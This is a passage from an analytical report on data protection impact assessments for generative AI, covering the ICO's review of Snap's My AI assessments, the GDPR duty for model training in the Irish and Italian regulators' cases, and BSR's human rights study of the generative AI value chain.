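The companies that process Copilot's data can also change. A consultant's post, *Anthropic Becomes Microsoft Subprocessor* (2026), argues that DPIAs for Copilot have been out of date since January 2026, when the AI developer Anthropic became one of Microsoft's data-processing subcontractors. Under Article 28, a processor with general permission to use subcontractors must tell customers about such a change and give them a chance to object. According to the post, customers usually have 30 days to object, after which the change counts as accepted. The post also estimates that updating an existing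 DPIA takes half a day to a day.

That estimate is plausible for the data flow diagram but much too low for accuracy. Different models make different mistakes, so the results of earlier test prompts lose most of their value when a supplier replaces the model. A finding about an 18-month retention period stays true until Microsoft changes the policy. The accuracy findings in the Dutch assessment, which were the hardest to produce without testing, therefore go out of date fastest.

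The Danish state's DPIA gives an idea of the work needed to keep an assessment current. *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), by the government's finance agency (Økonomistyrelsen) and its IT agency (Statens It), is 245 pages long. The agencies finished the first version on 1 December 2025 and a second, with updated content and annexes, twelve weeks later. SURF and SLM took about eight months between their last two sets of ratings. In July 2026, seven weeks after Microsoft announced the results of the latest reassessment, Campus Technology's *Microsoft Moving to Internally Developed AI Models in Office Apps* (2026) reported that Microsoft had begun to use its own models for some tasks in Excel and Outlook, partly to save money. This could improve privacy, since fewer companies may handle the data. The tests behind the May ratings cannot show whether the new models make more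 or fewer false statements about people.

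## What the UK regulator found in Snap's assessments of My AI

The Dutch testers had to assess Copilot from outside Microsoft, but the ICO obtained all five versions of Snap's own DPIA for My AI, the chatbot Snap added to Snapchat in 2023. The ICO compared them in a decision dated 21 May 2024. ICO's *Other decisions* (2024) lists the decision under its publication date, 19 June, which some accounts give as the date of the decision.

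### Five versions in nine months

Snap first considered adding generative AI to its app in January 2023. It finished its first DPIA on Friday 24 February and launched My AI the following Monday for subscribers to Snapchat+, the paid version of the app. Snap sometimes tests new features on these subscribers first. While only subscribers had My AI, until 18 April, about 35.5% of its daily users in the UK were aged 13 to 17, according to figures Snap gave the ICO, whereas teenagers made up about 14.5% of Snapchat's daily UK users. Snap dated a second version of the DPIA 13 April and opened the chatbot to everyone on 19 April. By May, Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023).

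In March Snap had asked the ICO for a meeting, with My AI on the draft agenda. They met on 20 April, a day after the general release. When the ICO then asked informally to see the DPIA, Snap replied that the document was a "live document" and that the company "was not minded to share it at this stage". Snap offered instead to answer eight questions from an ICO blog post on generative AI.

On 19 May the ICO issued an information notice, a formal demand that lets a company withhold very little. The third version of Snap's DPIA has the same date. A week later Snap handed over a fourth version, finished that day, and on 31 May it sent the first three with parts blacked out. It argued that the hidden parts, which included links to internal documents, were not material to the inquiry. The ICO insisted on seeing the full text and received it on 5 June. Snap later explained that its detailed assessments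 of privacy and risk were in the internal documents, which it called "Quips" and which the DPIAs listed as resources.

On 23 June the ICO opened a formal investigation and used a second information notice to request some of those documents. On 6 October it issued a preliminary enforcement notice setting out its provisional findings and the order it might make. That order, which the ICO never made, would have required Snap to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until the ICO confirmed in writing that a new DPIA complied with the law. In practice Snap would have had to withdraw the chatbot from the UK. Snap objected in writing on 3 November, sent a fifth version of the DPIA on 22 November and defended it at a hearing on 14 December.

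### What the first four versions lacked

The ICO's criticisms of the first four versions of Snap's assessment cover all four elements that Article 35(7) requires. These criticisms were provisional, and the ICO did not find a breach based on them in its final decision.

The description of the processing did not adequately explain how Snap used people's questions for advertising, which categories of data it used for this, or how long it kept each category. It also did not make clear what special category data the chatbot was likely to receive. The ICO noted that the chatbot processed data on users' ethnic origin and sexual orientation, citing Snap's own daily log of problems with My AI's answers. The fourth version referred readers to Snap's data science team for the number of people affected. None of the four versions addressed public concerns about generative AI, so the ICO pointed Snap to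 a Financial Times article and a warning from the National Cyber Security Centre.

The fifth version of Snap's assessment describes each step of the data's path through Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft. Snap keeps most conversations until the user deletes them or closes the account, and the metadata of each question for 180 days. These details affect the risk to users. For example, a 14-year-old's message about an eating disorder could harm the child for much longer if Snap keeps it for the life of the account than if Snap deletes it after a month.

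When assessing necessity and proportionality, Snap had compared My AI with the app's search function and older online services, but had not considered whether people tell a chatbot things they would not type into a search box. It considered this question in the fifth version of its assessment and concluded that users "are likely if anything to be more tentative when using My AI".

The ICO found three gaps in Snap's risk assessment: advertising aimed at teenagers, large-scale processing of special category data, and the chance that users, especially teenagers, would not understand what happens to their data. The ratings Snap did give were single words in a table, with no reasons.

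Some of the safeguards were inaccurate or did not address the risk they were listed against. The first two versions stated that every risk was worse for teenagers but listed no extra measures for them. All four relied on internal policies that supposedly almost eliminated the risk of somebody tracking conversations, but did not describe those policies. The first three cited a warning that users saw when they first opened the chatbot, which told them not to share confidential or sensitive information. Snap moved this warning from the opening notice to a support page in 2023 and gave no reason in the DPIA, although users were sharing sensitive data. It restored the warning on iPhones on 18 December and on Android phones on 22 December.

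The ICO found the DPIA compliant "as of 22 November 2023", although no phone showed the restored warning until nearly four weeks later. The law allows this, because Article 35(7)(d) requires a DPIA to describe the measures "envisaged", which need not be in place yet. But the earlier versions show why somebody should check the product as well as the document. For months, the warning appeared in a different place from the one given in Snap's DPIA.

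### The "high" risk that Snap accepted four times

Each of the first four versions of the assessment has a row for users aged 13 to 17, for whom Snap considered the other risks "compounded". Snap rated the likelihood of harm as probable, the severity as significant and the overall risk as high. It also rated the residual risk as high and marked it as accepted. Given these ratings, Snap should have consulted the ICO before the launch, but it did not.

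Snap told the ICO that the entry was a mistake and that the risk to teenagers should have read "medium". A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that at meetings between 22 and 24 February 2023 Snap had judged all high risks, including those to children, to be effectively mitigated. According to Snap, someone recorded the risk wrongly in the first version, and the team didn't notice the error there or in the next three.

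The ICO noted "some inconsistency" in Snap's account. Snap had called its process "careful, thorough and rigorous", yet an error of this importance had survived in four successive documents. The ICO still accepted that Snap had really assessed the risk as medium at the time, and therefore found no breach of the duty of prior consultation.

Article 36(1) applies where a DPIA "indicates" a high risk, and one of the four documents would have given any reader that impression. The ICO gave more weight to what Snap's staff had concluded than to what they had written. That is reasonable if the entry was a mistake, because a wrong word in a form does not make a product more dangerous, and a signed statement from a senior executive is proper evidence. But the first two versions contained no specific measure for teenagers that could have reduced the higher risk they faced. General safeguards may have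 reduced that risk, and the reasoning may be in the Quips or in notes of the February meetings, but the published decision does not set it out. The ICO also accepted that Snap had believed the risk to be medium, but did not find that it was.

The word made a large practical difference. If Snap had consulted the ICO on 24 February, the ICO would have had eight weeks to answer, until 21 April, which was after the general release. For a complex case, it would have had 14 weeks, until 2 June.

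Ruth Boardman, a data protection lawyer at Bird & Bird, suggests in *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs* that companies could have software flag every DPIA that records a high residual risk, so that somebody checks it for error. This would have caught the slip that Snap described. But it would also remind a team that a high rating obliges it to wait for the regulator, and a team close to a launch date may find it easier to lower the rating than to change the product.

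### Seven risks, including emotional reliance

The fifth version names seven risks:

1. My AI may give biased, inappropriate, harmful or misleading answers.
2. Users may share special category data or details of criminal offences, which would make a leak more harmful.
3. Somebody may gain access to conversations and use them without permission.
4. Teenagers may share too much, or rely too heavily on My AI for emotional support, authoritative answers and entertainment, and may become isolated or lonely as a result.
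5. Users without a subscription, who cannot remove My AI from the top of their chat list, may wrongly believe that it processes their data even if they never use it.
6. A user's city or region, combined with what the user types, may help to identify the user and expose them to physical harm.
7. My AI may process data about other people, who never chose to use it.

For users aged 13 to 17, Snap also worked through the 15 standards of the ICO's Children's code one by one.

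The fourth risk, emotional reliance, is the most notable because it goes well beyond what people usually expect a data protection document to cover. A lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot every evening may come to rely on it without any misuse of their data. Emotional reliance was not among the three gaps the ICO had identified, so Snap seems to have raised it independently. This is evidence that a DPIA can cover a psychological harm if the company writing it interprets "rights and freedoms" broadly enough.

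Snap's response to the risk is harder to judge. The ICO described four measures for teenagers. Snap tells OpenAI's model that the user is under 18, so that it answers sensitive questions suitably. In the opening notice, Snap advises teenagers to ask an adult if they are unsure about an answer. Parents can see whether their child uses My AI, and since early 2024 they have been able to switch it off. My AI also refuses to write essays, so that teenagers don't use it to do their homework for them. A parent who notices a problem can switch My AI off, but none of the four measures is designed for teenagers who have come to treat the chatbot as a friend.

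In an internal update of April 2023, Snap described My AI as an "AI best friend". The ICO quoted the phrase only to explain why users might disclose sensitive data. It did not ask whether a company can reduce emotional reliance on a product it designs for companionship, or report how Snap had rated this risk. US authorities later took action against Snap over My AI and its young users.

### The same two ratings with different results

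Snap rated its risks on the ICO's recommended grid. The decision gives enough detail on four of the ratings to compare them.

| Risk in the fifth version | Likelihood | Severity | Overall risk | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers see unsuitable content or advertisements (paragraph 126) | Probable | Significant | High | Medium |
| Profiling harms vulnerable teenagers (paragraph 127) | Remote | Significant | Medium | Low |
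| Users share special category data (paragraph 131) | Probable | Significant | Medium | Medium |
| Teenagers do not understand how My AI uses their data (paragraph 136) | Probable | Significant | High | Low |

Risks rated "probable" and "significant" are classed as high in two rows but as medium in the row on special category data. The ICO reported all three results without comment.

The most likely explanation is that "probable" refers to different events. Snap called it probable that My AI would *process* special category data. In Snap's account, harm arises only if somebody then discloses the data or uses it without permission. The chance of harm is the chance that a user shares something sensitive, multiplied by the chance that it then leaks or is misused, multiplied by the chance that this hurts the user. If, hypothetically, nine in ten users shared something sensitive and one in a hundred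 of those suffered a harmful leak, the chance of harm would be 0.9 × 0.01, or just under 1%, which few people would call probable. A remote likelihood with significant severity gives a medium risk, as in the row on profiling, so Snap's "medium" rating may be correct even though "probable" is the wrong likelihood for harm.

But under the ICO's guidance, organisations should assess the likelihood and severity "of the possible harm". Warwickshire County Council's form has a column headed "Likelihood of harm", as did the first four versions of Snap's assessment. If Snap rated the chance of harm in every row, the other two ratings would also need to be reviewed, because someone may see an unsuitable advertisement, or a teenager may misunderstand a privacy notice, without being harmed. If Snap instead rated the first event in each chain that could lead to harm, the risk from special category data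 should have been high.

That could have had legal consequences. Snap gave this risk the same rating before and after its safeguards, so by its own account they did not lower it by a whole level. If Snap had rated the risk high both times, it would have had to consult the ICO, though it might have credited its safeguards with more if it had started from a higher rating. The choice of which event a one-word rating describes can still determine whether a regulator sees a plan in advance, and the grid does not require anyone to state that choice.

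The profiling row has a different weakness. The reason the ICO quoted for Snap's low rating covers only advertisements inside the chat. Snap called the likelihood remote because neither it nor Microsoft profiles users to deliver advertisements "within the My AI service". But elsewhere in the same DPIA, Snap stated that it extracts keywords from users' questions to detect an interest in buying something, and that it uses them for advertising in My AI "and across Snap's service". The low rating may still be correct, for instance if teenagers' keywords never influence what they see in the rest of the app.

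The risk that Snap lowered most, from high to low, was that teenagers would not understand how My AI uses their data. Snap relied mainly on giving them clearer information. Researchers could test whether this works quite cheaply, by showing the notice to some 13-year-olds and asking them what it means. The ICO mentioned no such test when it accepted the analysis.

### What the ICO approved

The ICO found the fifth version of Snap's DPIA adequate, meaning that it covered the four required elements and gave reasons for its conclusions. For the DPIA to be correct as well, the risks would have to be about as likely and severe as it predicts, and the safeguards would have to work. On several points, the ICO said explicitly that it was not deciding whether Snap was right.

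| Snap's conclusion | What the ICO decided |
|---|---|
| Users are probably more cautious with My AI than with older services | Snap had considered the question; no finding on whether the answer is reasonable |
| Keeping certain data for a long time matches users' expectations | Snap had described the periods in enough detail; no finding on whether they are lawful |
| The public has certain expectations of how free online services use data | Snap had considered them; no finding on whether it understood them correctly |
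| Consent, contract and legitimate interests permit the processing | Snap had stated its legal bases; no assessment of whether they apply |

The ICO based its decision on documents, a witness statement, a hearing and correspondence. It did not report testing the chatbot the way the Dutch assessors tested Copilot. A tester using an account registered to a 13-year-old could have found out in an afternoon how My AI answered questions about alcohol.

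The first row of the table concerns whether people confide more in a chatbot than in a search box. Snap ran both, so rather than guess, an assessor with the logs could have sampled queries from each and counted how many mentioned health, sexuality or religion. Snap's claim that users are more cautious with My AI does not strictly contradict its view that they will probably share such data, since they might share even more elsewhere.

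The ICO's public statements were less careful than its decision. *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), which the ICO issued on 21 May, announced that Snap had shown that it "had implemented appropriate mitigations". A Snap spokesperson told the news site DIGIT that the company was pleased the ICO had accepted its "appropriate measures to protect our community". In the decision, published four weeks after the announcement, the ICO found that Snap had identified measures, explained how it expected them to work and introduced those for teenagers, but it did not find that the measures worked.

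### The case for judging only the assessment

Article 35 requires the controller to carry out an assessment but does not require the regulator to agree with it. Under the GDPR, the company that knows the product is responsible for forecasting its effects. The ICO relied on the test of "reasonable enquiry and consideration" from the 2019 case against South Wales Police. It could also have quoted the High Court's warning, later in the same judgment, that a court "will overstep the mark" if it tries to second-guess a controller's conscientious assessment. The warning applies less strongly to a regulator, which has more expertise and wider powers than a court, but the principle is similar.

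The ICO also kept its freedom to act later by withholding its approval. If it had endorsed Snap's retention periods in 2024, challenging them in 2026 would have been awkward. It said it would keep monitoring how Snap dealt with emerging risks.

The inquiry also led Snap to restore the warning about sensitive information, write down how long it keeps each kind of data, and add measures for teenagers. Snap conceded that it could have documented its assessment more clearly and said that it had changed its procedures worldwide. A fine for poor documentation might have achieved less. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Snapchat case a blueprint for regulator engagement on AI*, considers the case proof that constructive engagement can strengthen people's protection without sanctions, but he also warns that the decision is not an unequivocal "all clear".

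### The case against

The strictest legal objection comes from the same police case. Ed Bridges had challenged South Wales Police over cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. In *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*, the High Court held that an impact assessment need not identify the legal risks of the processing, and found the police DPIA good enough. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on the DPIA in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020). The police had discussed the right to private life and concluded that they would respect it. The court found that they had breached it, because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. Since the DPIA rested on a wrong conclusion, the court held that it had "failed properly to assess the risks", even though the police had tried to address the question.

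The ICO's decision on Snap cited only the first of these two judgments, although the ICO had taken part in the appeal and criticised the substance of the police DPIA there, including how it dealt with false matches and possible racial and gender bias. If a wrong legal conclusion can make a DPIA inadequate, the ICO could not be certain that Snap's was adequate without checking whether Snap had a lawful basis for using the data.

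This objection has limits. The appeal judges had already found the infringement on a separate ground, and they neither told regulators to search every DPIA for legal errors nor disapproved the High Court's general test. But an assessment fails even that test if it starts from a "demonstrably false" basis, and a regulator can discover that only by comparing the assessment with the facts. If Snap's logs had shown that teenagers told My AI far more than they typed into the search box, the comparison central to Snap's proportionality argument would have been demonstrably false.

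A second objection is that the ICO's approach rewards length. Boardman heads one of her lessons "Longer is better" and describes the added risk analysis as "padding out". She also suggests that large language models could make DPIAs better and cheaper by spelling out the reasoning and gathering the public concerns that the ICO wants to see. She is probably right about the cost. But the ICO treated detailed reasons as evidence that Snap had thought about the risks, and they are weaker evidence once a model can write plausible reasons for any rating in seconds. A test result or a count from the logs would be harder to fake convincingly.

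The third problem is timing. A DPIA is due before processing begins, but the ICO found Snap compliant only from 22 November 2023, almost nine months after the launch and seven after the general release. The decision contains no final finding on whether the DPIA of 24 February was good enough. The ICO reasoned that an order to produce a compliant DPIA is pointless once one exists. As Boardman points out, that reasoning doesn't apply to fines and reprimands for past conduct, but Snap received no sanction.

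The ICO was later stricter with Reddit about past failures. In February 2026 it fined Reddit £14.47 million, partly because the company had not carried out a DPIA on the risks to children before January 2025, according to the ICO's *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children's privacy failures* (2026). Addleshaw Goddard's *An analysis of the ICO's Reddit decision and Ofcom's comparable powers* explains that the later DPIA did not help Reddit because the breach the ICO found concerned the period before it. Reddit appealed but withdrew, and the ICO announced on 4 December 2026 that the fine was final (Wraight, 2026, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*).

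The two cases are not strictly comparable. Reddit is not a chatbot, and the ICO also penalised it for lacking reliable age checks and for lacking a lawful basis to use the data of children under 13, so it is unclear how much of the penalty was for the missing DPIA. Reddit had also written nothing on children during that period, whereas Snap had a cursory table before its launch. Together, the outcomes give companies a strong reason to write a DPIA before launching a product, but a much weaker reason to make it a good one before the regulator asks.

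## Whether the assessment duty reaches the training of a model

Snap's DPIA covered a chatbot built on a model that OpenAI had already trained. By that stage, the developer has collected the training data and the model has learned from it, including about the people in it. The GDPR makes no exception for training, so the developer may have to carry out its own DPIA before training starts. The Irish and Italian regulators each opened a case that could have clarified how this duty applies. As of December 2026, neither appears to have produced a decision that stands.

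### When training requires a DPIA

The duty applies only if the training data includes personal data. For a language model trained on the web, it almost always does. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Italian regulator's decision on ChatGPT, is a rare public record of what goes into such a model. OpenAI told the regulator that over 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It said it could not exclude personal information in advance, because the model needs it to learn how language works and to answer questions. The GDPR covers such information even when anyone can read it online.

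*Verantwoord vooruit* (2026), a policy paper by the Dutch data protection regulator (AP), divides the making of a generative model into data collection, data cleaning, training, fine-tuning for a particular use, and deployment. The AP says the GDPR applies from data collection if the data includes personal data, and continues to apply in the later steps unless the model is demonstrably anonymous.

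The processing must also be likely to cause high risk. Guidelines that the EU's regulators adopted in 2017 list nine warning signs, and a controller should normally do a DPIA if two are present. Training on a large part of the web involves at least three: large scale, sensitive data and new technology. A developer could object that training involves no decisions about individuals, and that a person named on one page among billions will probably never notice an effect. Most people in the data won't, but someone whose illness a local newspaper once reported might. The objection could support a low risk rating in a DPIA, but it is a poor reason for not doing the assessment.

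The controller for training is normally the developer, which decides why to train and on what data. OpenAI told the Garante that neither Common Crawl nor the companies that license data to OpenAI took part in preparing the training datasets. A company that later builds a product on the model is not responsible for that training, but it becomes a controller if it decides to fine-tune the model on its own customers' conversations.

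### When a trained model counts as anonymous

A developer that trains a model on personal data may have to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) even if none of the data remains in the finished model. If some does remain, organisations that store or run a copy of the model may also be processing personal data.

At its hearing before the Garante, OpenAI argued that its model is a set of numbers that help to predict the next word, not a database, and that personal data should count as "dematerialised" once the developer has turned it into tokens, the numbered fragments of text on which a model trains. The argument is partly right, since nobody can open the model file and look up a name. But OpenAI also said that it handles erasure requests by stopping the information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers and filtering it out of the training data for future models. Neither step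 removes anything from the current model, and the first would be unnecessary if the model could not produce the information.

The EDPB (2024) addressed the question in Opinion 28/2024 of 17 December 2024. According to Morrissey's *Two can keep a secret*, the Irish regulator had asked for the opinion to get a common approach across the EU. The EDPB did not accept that models trained on personal data are always anonymous, and told regulators to judge each claim of anonymity case by case.

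A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model itself, and an insignificant likelihood that a user could obtain such data by asking it questions, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A developer can support a claim of anonymity with records of how it chose and filtered its sources, how it trained the model and how well the model withstood known attacks.

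In a simple attack, a tester gives the model the first half of a passage from the training data, such as the start of an email signature, and checks whether the model completes it with the real phone number. The Opinion does not put a figure on "insignificant", and even a low rate can produce many disclosures. If one answer in 100,000 contained somebody's memorised phone number, a chatbot that gives ten million answers a day would disclose a hundred numbers a day. Outsiders have difficulty running the test because, without the training data, they often cannot tell a memorised number from an invented one. The developer is therefore by far the best placed to do this part of a DPIA.

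The EDPB also considered what happens after unlawful training, and distinguished three situations:

- The developer uses the model itself, and the model still contains personal data. Regulators must then decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful as well.
- Another organisation deploys such a model. It should first make an appropriate check on whether the developer trained the model unlawfully.
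- The developer makes the model truly anonymous before anyone deploys it. The GDPR then no longer applies to running the model, and the earlier breach does not affect the lawfulness of processing what users type in later.

In the second situation, customers have a duty that they may struggle to fulfil. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers describe the type of data they used, its origin and, in general terms, how they cleaned it. The AP doubts that this is enough for customers with a high-risk use to check the data for quality and bias. Customers would have much the same problem checking whether the training was lawful.

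The third seems generous to developers, since a company could break the law to collect its data, remove every trace of the people in it and keep a capable model. But the company would still be liable for the training, and anonymity is difficult to prove.

None of the four questions put to the EDPB was about Article 35, so the Opinion does not settle when a developer must do a DPIA for training. It does help an assessor decide what to examine.

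### The Irish inquiry into PaLM 2

On 12 September 2024, the Data Protection Commission (2024), Ireland's regulator, opened an inquiry into whether Google had complied with "any obligations that it may have had" to do a DPIA before it processed Europeans' personal data to develop PaLM 2. Google had announced this language model in May 2023 and used it in its chatbot Bard. According to Fortune (2024), Google said it took its GDPR obligations seriously and would work constructively with the regulator.

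The regulator could conclude from its inquiry that Google owed no DPIA, that it owed one and did it properly, or that it owed one and did it too late, badly or not at all. Other developers would learn more from any of these decisions than from the guidance. Google also suits this test because its European headquarters is in Dublin, so it can hardly argue that the GDPR did not yet apply to it.

No outcome appears to be public more than two years later. Google had replaced PaLM 2 with its Gemini models before the inquiry began, so a decision now would come too late to change how Google trained it. The decision could still affect how developers prepare for their next models.

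### The Italian case against OpenAI

Italy's regulator, the Garante, acted much faster, though not because of a missing DPIA. On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, and may have exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April it offered to lift the order on conditions, several of which concerned training. OpenAI had to explain its use of personal data to everyone affected, including people who had never used ChatGPT, and give them a way to object and to have false information corrected or deleted. It could also no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. ChatGPT was available in Italy again by the end of April.

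The Garante then used OpenAI's own DPIA as evidence. OpenAI and its lawyers began it on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February, twelve weeks after ChatGPT's public release and longer still after OpenAI had trained the underlying model. The Garante also received a separate, undated assessment of whether OpenAI's "legitimate interest" in training outweighed people's rights. In its formal charges, the Garante argued that neither document showed that OpenAI had chosen a legal basis before it started.

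The Garante, however, used the dates on the DPIA to support a charge that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis. It did not accuse OpenAI of breaching Article 35, so even if its decision had stood, it would not have established that training a language model requires a DPIA.

OpenAI's main defence on this point, which other companies could also raise, was that the GDPR did not apply to it before 30 November 2022 because it had no office in the EU, offered nothing to people there and did not monitor them. It argued that the law began to apply only once people in the EU had discovered ChatGPT and used it as a service. The Garante rejected that last claim and held that the GDPR applied from the day of the launch, because the test is whether the company intended to offer a service, and OpenAI had put a free, easy-to-use product online for the whole world.

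The Garante's answer is convincing for the period after the launch, but it leaves unclear whether the duty covers the earlier training. If the GDPR applies only from the launch, a developer outside the EU can finish training before it has to carry out a DPIA. The assessment can then change the filters and the next model, but not the data already used. However, the GDPR covers processing "related to" the offer of a service in the EU, which might include collecting data to build a worldwide product. OpenAI would probably reply that it released ChatGPT as a research preview and never expected it to become a major consumer product.

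The case produced one clear change, a way for non-users to object to OpenAI's use of their data. OpenAI confirmed that it introduced this only after the Garante intervened. Its March 2023 privacy policy had also given non-users no information. A DPIA before launch should have caught both problems, because it has to start by identifying whose data the developer uses.

On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. The decision later disappeared from the Garante's website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), though copies remain online.

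On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision because the wrong regulator had made it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country of a company's main EU office leads on cases that affect several countries. The Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its main EU office on 15 February 2024, while the Italian proceedings were under way. The Garante had sent Ireland the breaches it considered ongoing and kept those it considered finished. The court held that the Garante should have transferred everything. The court did not examine OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal, including those on the legal basis for training, so the judgment does not settle whether OpenAI broke the law.

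Lawyers disagree about what happens to the charges. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) expects the Irish regulator to take them up. *Establish, Then Escape*, an analysis by researchers at the AI-Regulation Chair in Grenoble, doubts that it can, because OpenAI had no Irish office at the time of the conduct. If it cannot, no regulator could punish what happened around the launch, and other companies could escape pending fines by opening an EU office in time. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that pending cases move to the new lead regulator and continue there. This supports the first view, but the opinion is not binding, and *Establish, Then Escape* suggests that the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide.

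The case history in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* ends with the annulment. There appears to be no public record of an appeal to Italy's highest court or of an Irish decision on the same charges.

In a later case, in July 2026, the Garante fined the US company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000 for several breaches, including a late DPIA, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. The reported findings concern the service and its safeguards for minors, and do not mention the training of the model.

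### Current guidance and the Digital Omnibus

Developers must therefore rely mostly on guidance. The AP considers it possible to develop generative AI lawfully but sees unresolved difficulties. In February 2026 it promised a separate legal analysis within the year. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, revised its guidance for them on generative AI in October 2025. These institutions have their own data protection regulation with a similar DPIA duty, so the guidance does not bind companies such as Google or OpenAI.

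The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would replace the national lists of processing that does or does not require a DPIA with common EU lists, and would introduce a common template and method. It would also state that developers may rely on legitimate interest to train AI, subject to safeguards, and would make some allowance for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite efforts to remove it. If a common list named AI training, it could settle the question in the PaLM 2 inquiry for future models.

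In February 2026, the AP noted that the package still needed approval from the member states and the European Parliament. In June, ADVANT Nctm still treated its outcome as open. Until a final text takes effect, the current Article 35 continues to apply.

### What a DPIA for training can examine

Before training, an assessor can examine where the training data comes from. OpenAI said it left out websites with large amounts of personal data and collected nothing from the dark web. An assessor with access to the dataset could sample it, count the remaining names, addresses and medical details, and ask whether the model would be any worse without the sites they came from.

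Such checks can also catch mistakes in the paperwork. The Garante's summary of the hearing describes OpenAI's "deduplication" as meaning that the model learns only from information that appears several times on the web. But the word normally means deleting repeated copies, which developers do partly because models memorise repeated text more easily. The summary may be garbled, but a DPIA with the same description would credit the developer with a safeguard that might not exist.

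A developer can't test for memorisation until the model is finished, which was also true of the accuracy tests for EduGenAI. The developer can estimate the risk from earlier models, but then has to test the new one before release and update the DPIA.

The DPIA should also establish how people can object, preferably before training, while their data is still easy to remove. OpenAI pointed out that website owners can block its web crawler. This helps a newspaper that wants to keep its articles out of the training data, but not a person named in one of them, who doesn't control the newspaper's website.

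Dangerous capabilities mostly fall outside the assessment duty. The AP counts models that generate molecular structures as generative AI. A developer could train one without any personal data, and the GDPR would then not require a DPIA even if the model could design a poison. The web data used to train a chatbot does include personal data, but a given danger comes from that personal data only if it would disappear once the developer removed every person from the dataset. A model that learned to attack computer networks from manuals and public code would be about as dangerous without the programmers' names. A model that can work out where somebody lives from their holiday photos is a less clear case. It may well have learned this from pictures of real people, so a DPIA could reasonably cover it.

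The GDPR does not apply to a truly anonymous model, whatever else that model can do, so better privacy protection can even take a model outside its scope. The EU's AI Act has separate safety rules for the most powerful models, whether or not their training data was personal.

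## Human rights assessments by consultants and governments

If an insurer introduces a chatbot and then hires fewer call centre staff, a human rights assessment can cover the lost jobs. A DPIA would probably leave them out because they do not result from handling personal data. The consultancy BSR had its own specialists, who knew human rights law well, study generative AI as a whole rather than a particular product. Dutch public bodies ask teams of their own staff to answer a fixed list of questions about one algorithm. These teams knew their own systems but often had nobody with human rights expertise.

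### BSR's study of the value chain

BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) covers five groups: suppliers of data, developers of general-purpose ("foundation") models, "downstream" developers that build products on those models, deployers, and individual users. For ChatGPT, OpenAI belongs to the first four, since it produces some of its own training data, trains the model, builds the chatbot and offers it to the public. BSR left out suppliers of hardware and data centres, although it acknowledges they pose human rights risks too.

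BSR took its list of rights from the usual UN instruments and added the treaties on racial discrimination, women, torture, migrant workers, disabled people and children. It then reviewed existing research, interviewed people across the industry, and consulted academics and civil society organisations. It also drew on its own earlier, unpublished assessments of generative AI products. BSR does not mention interviews with people harmed by generative AI in its description of the method. The UN Guiding Principles allow assessors to consult experts and representatives as a substitute when they cannot reach those affected.

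B-Tech, a project of the UN human rights office, provided part of the groundwork. BSR worked with it on three papers, including a 2023 taxonomy of generative AI's human rights risks. Such a taxonomy sorts possible harms by the rights they affect, so that an assessor can check for omissions. BSR says that the UN, companies and academics had already identified many or all of the risks in its study. BSR restated them as human rights risks and connected each one to what the five groups do or fail to do.

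The risks fall under six headings: equality; access to information; privacy; economic, social and cultural rights; bodily integrity; and freedom of thought and opinion. BSR did not rate them by likelihood and severity. It reasoned that the number of people affected will almost always be very large, but that the gravity of a harm and the chance of repairing it depend on the case. It also considered it less informative to analyse likelihood for a whole industry than for one product. This is better than inventing a rating, because the harm from a chatbot's false answer depends on whether it concerns, for example, the year of a film or the dose of a medicine. But a company that can fix only some of the problems cannot use the study to decide which to fix first.

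BSR also lists benefits, such as wider access to education and health care, but does not subtract them from the risks. Under the Guiding Principles, a company may not excuse harm to some people by pointing to the good it does for others. Where two rights conflict, BSR asks whether restricting one of them serves a legitimate purpose, whether a milder restriction would work, and whether the restriction discriminates. For example, a chatbot that answers any chemistry question helps students but could also help a poisoner. BSR's approach would favour refusing a narrow set of dangerous requests over refusing to discuss chemistry, but it does not specify which requests to refuse.

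### How five groups can contribute to one biased hiring tool

The study is most useful for its account of "risk pathways", the acts and omissions through which each group can contribute to a harm. In one example, an employer screens job applications with a chatbot that favours some groups of applicants over others who are similarly qualified.

| Group | Its part in the example | Other risks BSR assigns to the group |
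|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Sells a dataset with more CVs from qualified men than from qualified women, and does not document this | Poor pay and conditions for the people who label data |
| Foundation model developer | Does not correct the model's preference for male names | Overconfident testing, poor choices about release, too little transparency |
| Downstream developer | Builds a screening tool, does not test it for bias, and sells it to the public sector | Weak filters, no channel for complaints |
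| Deployer | Does not teach staff to use a manual mode that hides names and countries of origin | Ineffective human oversight, little knowledge of the developer's safeguards |
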